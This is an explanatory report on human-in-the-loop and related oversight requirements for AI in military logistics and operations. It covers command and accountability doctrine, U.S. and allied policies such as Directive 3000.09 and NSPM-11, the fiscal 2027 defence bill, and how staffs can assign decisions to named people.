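# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI in military sustainment and operations

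## What command, accountability and human control mean

Human-in-the-loop requirements prohibit an AI system from carrying out an action until a person approves it. Armed forces apply them to weapons and to the supply, repair and transport work that supports combat. For example, a brigade may have a fuel convoy on the road to its northern battalion when planning software recommends sending it south instead. The software predicts from fuel levels, road reports and the next day's orders that the southern battalion will run out of fuel by morning. The brigade commander, a colonel, has twenty minutes to accept or refuse before the convoy reaches the fork. If she chooses wrongly, one of the battalions will stop moving for lack of fuel. She is accountable for the result, even if a major on her staff made the choice in her name.

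### Sustainment and the work AI does in it

Sustainment is the supply, maintenance, transport, medical and personnel support that keeps a force able to fight. Official definitions differ in scope. The U.S. Army's *ADP 4-0 Sustainment* (2019) lists four elements: logistics, financial management, personnel services and health service support. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 4-0 Sustainment* lists only logistics and personnel services. NATO's definition, which appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Sustainment of Operations*, also includes military engineering and contracts. Under the wider definitions, hiring a haulage firm and evacuating a casualty are both sustainment decisions, though a mistake in hiring wastes money and one in evacuation can kill someone. Sustainment also determines how far and how long a force can operate, so a decision about fuel can determine whether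 an attack happens.

Much of AI's work in sustainment is reading, summarising and forecasting. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo worldwide, put data specialists on its operations floor during the 2026 Iran war, and they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One app summarised the past day's movements for the commander, including late ones, in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours. In maintenance, the Army is piloting an assistant that finds the right passage in a repair manual and lets soldiers record faults for a supervisor to vet. Early versions made things up, so the developers had the AI pull its answers directly from the manuals (Lawrence, 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*).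 Predicting repairs is still a goal. The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*), and the Army is using AI and robot boats for its own Pacific logistics (Hlad, 2026, *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics*). In combat operations, AI picks out and tracks possible targets and steers some drones during the attack. Sustainment and combat operations increasingly share software. Transportation Command built its apps in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that also detects potential targets in imagery and sensor data. The Army's new command network, which it declared ready to expand in July 2026, also joins data on fires, logistics and airspace that older systems kept apart (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army leaders*).

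### Command: what a commander can give away

Command authority is the lawful power to direct forces and set priorities. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, states that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". *Army Command Policy* (2026), an Army regulation, restricts command to commissioned and warrant officers, and no civilian except the President may exercise it. Software can therefore do staff work for a commander but cannot hold command.

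Commanders delegate much of their authority because they could not function otherwise. ADP 6-0 sets the limit: "While commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority they receive, and the commander answers for what they do with it. The regulation lets commanders assign portions of their responsibility as well as their authority, but they keep overall responsibility and remain responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". The two texts are consistent if responsibility for a task is separated from responsibility for the outcome. A colonel can make her major responsible for routing convoys, but she remains responsible for whether the brigade has fuel.

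This rule applies whether a commander delegates work to a person or to a program. If she lets software redirect convoys, she has chosen how her command will operate, and whatever the software does is an action of her command.

The American approach to how much a commander should delegate is called mission command. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, known together as the commander's intent, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. U.S. Army doctrine justifies this by arguing that no one person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them. Routes become impassable, for example, and units use up supplies faster than planned. The doctrine cites an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the opposing army and damage its resources, but left him to decide how. Sherman replied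 with a plan that showed he understood Grant's intent.

A commander's intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may use initiative during an operation, and commanders reserve some decisions for themselves. They tighten control when many units have to move in step, as in an air assault, and loosen it in a pursuit. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) goes further by dropping mission command as the single model and placing it at one end of a spectrum, with a prescriptive style at the other.

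Suppose a colonel intends the southern battalion to attack at dawn and says everything else can wait. The lieutenant leading a convoy hears at a fork in the road that the southern tanks are nearly empty, and he cannot reach headquarters. Under mission command, he may act on the colonel's intent and turn south without asking. A capable AI system may well interpret a written statement of intent sensibly too, but it cannot be held accountable in the way the lieutenant can. He has to explain himself to his commander, who can praise, retrain or remove him. A program can produce an explanation, but it has no rank or career and cannot bear a penalty. A person therefore has to take on its share of the accountability, and someone has to decide who that is before the convoy leaves.

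### Responsibility, accountability and legal liability

The Australian doctrine distinguishes responsibility from accountability, though generals, like most people, often use the terms interchangeably. Responsibility is the expectation that a person will do a duty to an accepted standard. Accountability is accepting the outcome, and for commanders it applies "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". In practice, an identified person has to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Legal liability is narrower than either, because a court needs grounds in law before it can punish someone or order compensation.

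Responsibility, accountability and criminal guilt can fall on three different people. Suppose a colonel has authorised her major to approve fuel diversions. At a forward depot, a sergeant has been selling stolen fuel and entering false stock levels to hide the theft. Those levels show that the depot has plenty, so the software recommends sending the next convoy elsewhere. The major compares the figures with the previous day's report, sees nothing odd and approves. Two days later, a company that draws on the depot runs out of fuel under fire. The major was responsible for the diversion, since it was his job to get it right. The colonel is accountable for the stranded company, although she had never heard of that convoy. The sergeant committed the crime. The major must still explain to the colonel how he used her authority, and he may have a good explanation.

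A commander can be criminally liable for what subordinates do, but the test is much stricter than the test for accountability. Under Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code Act 1995, as the Australian Defence Force summarises it, a commander is liable for a subordinate's breach of the law of armed conflict if the commander knew of the breach or was reckless about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report it. A colonel whose staff trusted a bad forecast is fully accountable but does not come close to meeting the test for criminal liability.

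The doctrine illustrates accountability with a 2017 American raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, an aircraft was destroyed and, by the military's estimate, there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. The head of U.S. Central Command testified publicly that he accepted responsibility for what was and was not done in his region, using "responsibility" for what the doctrine calls accountability. The doctrine warns against treating accountability mainly as punishment. It attributes most errors to misunderstood expectations or to a gap between what people expected and what the force could do, and punishment fixes neither. Both problems could plausibly arise in a headquarters that has just installed new software.

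### In the loop, on the loop, and preset limits

Decision-support software, such as the convoy software in the opening case, ranks, predicts or recommends, but leaves the decision and any action to a person. When software can carry out an action itself, there are three common arrangements for keeping it under human control.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out the action until a person approves it. The convoy software drafts the new route, but the drivers do not receive it until the colonel or her major approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The software sends the route to the drivers, and the major can cancel it if he notices in time. With preset limits, a person sets bounds beforehand on place, time, quantity or type of action, and the system needs no further approval within them. The colonel might let the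 software redirect up to three trucks at a time, in daylight, inside the brigade's own area, and never those carrying fuel for the field hospital. In all three arrangements a person can override the system, which means rejecting or reversing what it recommended or did, but the timing differs, and with a human on the loop the override may come after the trucks have turned.

Missile defence is a military example of preset limits. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's command and control centre, describes a system that can respond by itself within established parameters when every subsystem shows a green signal and a threat is approaching. The speed is useful because several incoming missiles could overwhelm a human operator. But the people who set the parameters have to decide in advance how the system can respond, and Scherrenburg warns that circumstances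 may arise that they did not foresee.

These arrangements describe how people use a machine, so its technical ability does not determine which one applies. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every engagement, which puts that person in the loop. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone presents its strikes as fully human-operated, but some analysts called the drone fully autonomous after it was used in Libya without a data link to an operator. The maker disputes that. In DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, the nearest equivalent to a human in the loop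 is the "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

One system can also sit in several categories at once. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could correct its own flight path after losing the radio signal, pick out and prioritise targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Asking whether that drone had a human in the loop produces an argument, because the answer is yes for choosing the target group and no for the last stretch of flight. An unmanned supply boat would raise the same difficulty without a warhead. A commander might divide up its functions like this:

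| What the boat does | Form of human control |
|---|---|
| Estimates fuel use and arrival time | Decision support |
| Steers around other vessels inside an approved lane | Preset limits |
| Docks by itself while a harbour operator watches with a stop button | Human on the loop |
| Leaves the lane or changes its destination | Human in the loop |

A requirement that "the boat" must have a human in the loop is too vague for the boat's designers, who need to know which functions must wait for a person, who that person is, and what happens if nobody replies.

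### What human control protects

Armed forces have three separate reasons for wanting a person at these points. The first is authority, because the people who lawfully hold command should direct forces and set priorities. The second is accountability, because an identified person has to answer for the decision afterwards. The third is judgement, which requires someone to weigh the case with enough time and information, and with real freedom to refuse. A single approval button often fails to provide all three, even when it appears to.

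An officer might receive two hundred recommended truck movements in a shift and approve them all without reading them. The officer still exercises authority, because no truck moves without the consent of someone entitled to give it. The officer is also still accountable, because their name is on each order and the colonel can hold them to it. But the officer exercises no judgement, because the software is making the decisions, and the log would look the same if the officer had studied each case.

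The loss can be subtler than that and can affect even an attentive officer. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that AI which ranks, frames and filters information partly settles a decision before the human sees it, while the pace of operations leaves less time to reconsider. The operator keeps the formal authority but gradually becomes a supervisor. The essay reports no experiment, so it cannot show how often this happens or how much it changes decisions, but its argument is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Transportation Command's 15-second summary illustrates the concern. Those four or five people spent hours with the movement data, and some of them would presumably have noticed an entry that looked wrong. A general who reads only the summary has more time to think but fewer colleagues who have seen the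 underlying data.

Shackelford and Lilly (2026), two Army sustainment officers, argue in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* that commanders should treat an "optimal" recommendation as a starting point and know where its numbers came from. In a maintenance forecast, the source may be a supply specialist typing in a vehicle's mileage and hours. If those entries are wrong, reading the forecast carefully will not help much. An approval step does not provide the knowledge of the supply system or the attention to the screen that judgement, as Shackelford and Lilly describe it, requires.

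People can also exercise judgement over a system without having command authority. Suppose a contractor's engineer who understands the software better than anyone in the headquarters examines each diversion closely and stops the bad ones. The trucks would probably go to sensible places, but a person with no command authority would be deciding which battalion gets fuel, and the colonel's priorities would count only as far as the engineer shared them.

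Accountability can also be missing when command and human control are present. Suppose three qualified officers share one login at the convoy desk. Each is entitled to approve diversions and reads the recommendations properly, but the record shows only that "the desk" approved the move south. If the northern battalion then runs dry, the colonel still answers to her superior for it, but she cannot find out which officer decided or what that officer knew at the time.

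## Which laws and policies require a human decision

The colonel with the fuel convoy may want to know whether any rule requires her or her major to approve each diversion. The best-known American policy on military autonomy covers weapons, so it does not apply to her software. No other single rule covers every kind of sustainment AI in enough detail to answer her question. The rules that bind a given system depend on whether it is a weapon, whether it counts as a "national security system" under American law, and what her service's regulations require for the decision the software supports.

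### Directive 3000.09 and the weapons it covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the policy on weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

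Under the directive, a weapon may pick and attack its own targets without a person approving every shot, provided people exercised enough judgement at some point, for example when they chose the area, the hours and the kind of target. The directive does not define "appropriate" judgement, but it sets conditions for the weapon. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which steps are the operator's and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off. The military departments must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgement.

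The level of scrutiny depends mainly on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator does. An operator who sends a munition against a particular column of tanks has selected a specific target group, even if the munition chooses which tank to hit first. If the operator instead sends it to attack any tank of a certain model it finds, the munition selects the target, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

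The munition is then an autonomous weapon, and three of the department's most senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing. In the second, the officials must verify that tests and training have demonstrated that people can exercise judgement over the weapon. Each review also requires a legal review. If later changes to the algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment take the weapon outside what the officials approved, they must review it again.

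Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. An operator-supervised system does not need this review to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, as long as the system fires only at materiel (equipment). "Operator-supervised" means that the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The missile defences described by Scherrenburg would probably qualify for this exemption. A similar exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable parts of the enacted fiscal 2026 defence act.

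### The gap for unarmed systems

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, even those that steer themselves, or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. These two exclusions cover nearly all sustainment AI, including the convoy software, Transportation Command's movement summaries and the Army's repair-manual assistant.

The directive does not apply to an unmanned supply boat that carries only fuel, even if the boat crosses a busy harbour by itself. If the navy mounts a gun on the boat that fires at incoming drones without waiting for an operator, the gun is an autonomous weapon and the human-judgement standard applies. The gun is exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment to defend the boat. If the navy also wants the gun to fire at people on a pier, the exemption no longer applies and the three officials have to approve it. In all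 three cases, the boat's choice of which unit to supply stays outside the directive, because supplying fuel is not a use of force.

Drawing the line there makes sense. The directive exists to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and a parts forecast cannot cause one. Transportation Command could hardly have built 33 apps in two weeks of war if each had needed three senior signatures. But the line depends on whether a system is armed, which is a poor guide to how much harm its decisions can do. An unarmed program can get people killed by sending fuel to the wrong battalion or helping to clear a helicopter with a cracked part for flight.

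The directive's coverage of software that recommends targets is less clear. It covers weapons that cue and prioritise targets for an operator, but a separate planning platform that lists targets on an officer's screen is arguably not a weapon. If it is not, it falls into the same gap as the convoy software, even though its output leads directly to a strike.

Some general duties still apply inside the gap. The directive reproduces five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, which cover all of the department's AI. Personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Engineers must make it possible to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify who must approve anything, or when. Army Command Policy, a regulation with firmer consequences for the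 colonel, makes commanders responsible for everything their command does. That includes a fuel diversion, but the regulation does not require her to review one beforehand either.

### What NSPM-11 requires of commanders

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies and the entire Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It applies to sustainment because it is not limited to weapons.

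The assurance clause matters most for logistics software. It requires agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Someone must therefore be able to monitor the convoy software and correct it, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The definition doesn't specify who must do the monitoring.

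The memorandum also defines "chain of command" as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. Software is not an individual, so it cannot be part of that chain. This matches the Army's doctrine that a person commands, though the memorandum leaves others to determine which individuals in the chain make which decisions.

The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests. Under it, commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command, meaning the obligations set out just before the clause: not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The clause therefore covers a commander whose software misuses Americans' personal data,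 but one whose software strands a battalion answers for it under ordinary command doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum more broadly, as preserving "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". Nobody can enforce the memorandum against the government in court, because it creates no legal rights.

NSPM-11 also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The framework published with Biden's memorandum required human oversight and clear human accountability for AI uses it classed as high-impact, whether or not they involved a weapon. Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to issue a replacement governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. It is unclear whether they have done so. NSPM-11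 provides for a classified annex, so parts of the new rules may never be public.

The Secretary of War had the same 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and he must now have it reviewed every year. No public text of an update had been found by early December, so the January 2023 directive is the latest public version and the one to work from. Meanwhile, the department has been reorganising. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting up the command, which Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If the command goes ahead, its officers may start work under a directive that is about to change.

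### When civilian rules apply to logistics software

The new governance policy will cover only "national security systems", and much logistics software may not qualify. Under federal law, that category includes systems used for the command and control of forces and systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. But the mission-critical group excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as those for payroll, finance and logistics.

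A forecasting tool for an ordinary warehouse, on an unclassified network, could therefore fall under the Office of Management and Budget's AI rules for the rest of government, set out in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum requires human oversight, intervention and accountability when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This requirement would not cover a tool that reorders printer paper, but it might cover one that drives decisions about whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

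The convoy software probably counts as a national security system, since sending fuel to one battalion before an attack looks like command and control. Until the new policy appears, a routine maintenance tool may therefore carry a clearer duty of human oversight than the software a colonel relies on in combat. NSPM-11 directs officials to keep the two sets of rules as consistent as is appropriate, which would narrow the difference if they follow it closely.

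### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put human control of autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and made it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, and fail-safes would have to allow manual control. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

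Some of these provisions repeat the directive, but the requirement to record targeting logic goes further, because the directive requires auditable technology and not a record of each choice. The draft would also write the existing senior review into statute, so that a future secretary could not drop it just by reissuing the directive. Much of the text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and some came from the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgement in the use of force. The Republican majority accepted the text into the main draft.

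Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, or to monitor and profile individuals in the United States. The committee nevertheless urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the same bill directs the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". The Arms Control Association pointed out a practical weakness: the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, in a year when the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

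The draft offered little for sustainment because its duties concern the use of force. A fuel planner, for example, has no target-selection logic to record. The incident repository might have covered sustainment tools. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco described it as a way to track when AI systems break down, which could include a maintenance tool that misses a fault.

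The House committee's draft addressed the other gap, which concerns recommendation software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The guidelines would cover targeting software that is not itself a weapon. They might also cover the convoy software on the night before an attack, if someone argued that fuelling the tanks is an operational decision associated with force. They would not cover a stock forecast at a depot in Ohio. Rocco was unimpressed by the House draft overall and criticised it for failing to strengthen human control requirements for autonomous weapons.

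LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a Senate vote to take up the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated language based on both bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported, however, that each chamber had published its own version that day and that the two still had differences to settle, and the bill was not yet law.

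It is not confirmed whether the Senate's human-control provisions survived the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the House version of 8 December, has a section on operational autonomy for unmanned surface vessels in its research and testing title. That section could matter for supply boats. None of the headings in that title matches the Senate's rules on supervision, intervention or records, but those rules could be elsewhere in the bill. Anyone planning to rely on them should first check that the final act includes them.

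### Allied and international policies

British policy covers sustainment more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, applies to AI across all of defence, including maintenance and supply software. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and assess the ethical risks of their AI projects. It builds on principles from 2022, which require people to establish who is responsible for a system and define how humans will control it throughout its life. A British logistics officer would therefore have someone to ask about the convoy software and should find a document describing how people control it, but she would not necessarily have to approve each diversion. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement",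 which is about as open to interpretation as the American standard.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, cover defence AI that allies develop or consider deploying, and they do not exempt logistics. One principle calls for clear human responsibility to ensure accountability. The principles are political commitments that each member has to turn into its own rules. Officers from several countries in a joint supply headquarters could therefore use the same software under different national rules.

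Australia's published position on autonomy focuses on weapons. In a 2019 paper for UN talks, Australia described a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design through training to its use, so that human control does not depend on a single approval. This approach would also suit cargo systems, but the paper does not cover them, and Australia's general policy on AI in government exempts the defence portfolio. The Australian command doctrine described earlier does cover logistics, because it makes commanders accountable for outcomes whatever tools their staff used.

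The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and calls for use within "a responsible human chain of command and control", senior oversight of high-consequence applications, and training that reduces automation bias. The training commitment is the most useful one for a convoy desk, where an officer may have two hundred recommendations to approve in a shift.

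UN negotiations are unlikely to close the gap soon. The talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so even a successful treaty would not cover logistics. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that American and Russian opposition put any agreement on international rules in doubt. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military uses of AI beyond weapons, but it places no duty on officers who use AI.

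### Duties under the law of war

The law of war places duties on states and people, whatever software a force uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons. Targeting software might count as a means of warfare because it can change how a force attacks, but supply software normally would not.

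The protocol's rules on precautions apply more directly to human decisions, because they require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States also accepts, as a matter of policy, a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who approves an AI recommendation to attack is deciding on an attack under these rules, and still has a duty to verify the target whatever the software's confidence score.

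Some of these precautions apply to logistics. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, a term that includes troop movements according to the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol. As far as feasible, they must also avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A fuel depot is usually a military objective. If planning software recommends a site beside a school because the road is good, the law requires the people responsible to consider the school, even though Directive 3000.09 does not apply.

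### The argument over the American approach

The oldest complaint about the American standard is that it is vague. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lacked a clear definition before the Senate tried to supply one, and still lacks one. American officials have defended the vagueness at UN talks by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This argument is convincing for weapon design. A crew facing twenty incoming missiles can exercise judgement only by setting the system's parameters beforehand, while an officer planning a strike near a hospital may have hours to decide. The argument is weaker after something goes wrong, because an officer under investigation needs to know how much judgement would have been enough. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that the directive's definitions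 should be updated but its structure kept.

NSPM-11 has provoked a sharper dispute. The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and that the chain of command already provides accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as part of a wider agenda that has sought to roll back Biden-era oversight requirements. The administration is right that commanders were accountable before any AI policy existed, but accountability does not by itself give them the time or information to make decisions well.

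The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called in October for robust guardrails in the defence bill. Rocco cites a poll in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement rather than being left entirely to AI. The Pentagon's own directive also requires human judgement over the use of force, so the result is less critical of the Pentagon than it may appear.

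This dispute is rarely about fuel, spare parts or transport. For an unarmed system, the most specific requirement for a human decision will often be one that a service or commander has written for the task.

### Finding the rule for a system

The table applies the public rules as they stood in early December 2026. The rows are American unless marked otherwise.

| System type | Binding rule | What it requires of a person |
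|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, with senior review | Three senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding; commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over its use |
| Supervised defence of a base, crewed platform or unmanned vessel, firing only at equipment | Directive 3000.09, usually without senior review | An operator watches and can end an engagement |
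| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Directive 3000.09, without senior review | An operator selects each target or specific target group |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Law of war; White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Whoever decides on the attack takes feasible steps to verify the target |
| Unarmed supply boat or cargo drone | NSPM-11; service safety rules | Someone can monitor it and correct it; no general duty to approve each action |
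| Convoy or resupply planning in operations | NSPM-11; command regulations | The commander answers for the result; no general duty to approve each recommendation |
| Routine logistics software outside national security systems | M-25-21, if the use is high-impact | People oversee the system and can intervene |
| Any British defence AI | JSP 936 | A senior officer oversees responsible use; project teams define how people control the system |

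## Deciding which decisions need a person, and in what form

For most sustainment software, the public rules require that someone be able to monitor and correct the system, but they don't specify which decisions must wait for a person. The colonel's staff has to determine that before turning on the convoy software. The staff can first list every decision the software affects, then name the person who has authority over each one, and then choose a form of control.

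U.S. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, already sorts some of its work in a similar way. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all of the work still had a human in the loop. He also said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, which helps explain the pressure to let agents do some tasks unsupervised.

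### Listing the decisions, including the hidden ones

The list has to name decisions rather than systems, because one system can come under several forms of control, as the unmanned supply boat does. In *The End of the Loop*, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the loop labels so confusing that he would drop them. Listing decisions one by one keeps the labels and removes most of the ambiguity.

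The major sees the convoy software's recommendation to send the fuel south. By then, the software has already selected which of two conflicting fuel reports to use, which routes to compare and which to show first. It has also left out some information. Suppose it displays a battalion only when it forecasts less than eight hours of fuel. The western battalion, which has nine hours of fuel and is at the end of a road that floods, would not appear on the screen, so the major would have no recommendation about it to override.

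Annett and Giordano write that in intelligence and surveillance work, options chosen by a machine have already narrowed what people thought possible before any human review began, though they give no figures. DiNapoli describes an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets in an area. Because she words the request carefully, she appears to control the result, but he calls her control an illusion if the platform's developers do not understand how it picks the ten. A reviewer who checks all ten also learns nothing about the targets the platform left out.

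Designers can also hide a decision in a default setting. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew. As DiNapoli recounts, safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The mode the crew was using let other stations on the ship take over the steering unilaterally, so a software setting partly determined who could take the helm. Control moved to another station by accident, and the crew lost track of who was steering.

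Some decisions are made outside the headquarters. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists six things a state should control when it uses a commercial model: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models and reviewers, which version of the model runs, what the system refuses or escalates, what it logs, and who gives final approval. Most staffs would think of final approval, but the version is easier to forget, and an update on the eve of an attack could change every recommendation the major sees.

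### Naming who holds the authority

Each entry on the list then needs a named holder. For the convoy software, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it if nobody assigns it | Who should hold it | Can that person delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which battalion has priority for fuel | Whoever set the software's weightings | The colonel | No, though her staff may advise |
| How low a forecast must fall before a battalion appears on screen | The developer | The brigade logistics officer | No, because it determines what everyone else sees |
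| Whether to divert a particular convoy | Whoever is at the desk | The major | Yes, to named officers on each shift |
| What happens if nobody answers in time | The developer | The colonel | No |
| When to install a new version of the model | The supplier | The Army office that manages the software | Yes, but not to the supplier |

Whether someone may delegate a decision depends first on law and regulation, then on what the commander has reserved for herself, and also on whom the decision affects. A colonel commanding a brigade can let a major on her staff move fuel between her battalions, but neither of them can take fuel from a neighbouring brigade, even if the software's suggestion is sensible. The division commander has to hold that authority.

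Placing authority too high also causes problems. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) warns that keeping authority to release autonomous weapons with the Secretary of War or a theatre commander would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. He would vary the level of authority by theatre and weapon. Joint task forces or divisions would authorise the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions could authorise others. The same reasoning applies to fuel. If the colonel must approve every diversion herself, convoys will wait at road junctions while she sleeps, and eventually someone will approve a diversion in her name.

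### Four forms of control

Two of the forms, **approval before action** and **preset limits**, are already familiar. With a **veto period**, which is a form of human on the loop, the system announces its next action, waits a set time and then acts unless someone objects. With **review afterwards**, a person examines what the system did and corrects how it will act next time.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto period have opposite effects when the reviewer doesn't answer, though they look alike on a screen. Suppose a system recommends rerouting a convoy south while the major reviewing the change is dealing with a mortar attack. If the major doesn't answer, the convoy stays on its old route under an approval requirement but goes south under a veto period. The staff therefore has to ask which outcome is safer when everyone is busy.

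Five criteria help with the choice. Severity and reversibility together determine how much harm a mistake does. A truck sent to the wrong depot loses an afternoon if it can turn round, and far more if the road behind it closes. The time available determines whether anyone can approve the action, and a person's ability to judge the output determines whether that approval is useful. A major who knows that a bridge is down can improve on the software's forecast, but without such independent information can do little except agree with it. The error rate shows how many mistakes the human check has to deal with, provided the staff measured it in conditions like those where the software will be used, since a forecast that is accurate at a base in Kansas may be poor in mud and under fire.

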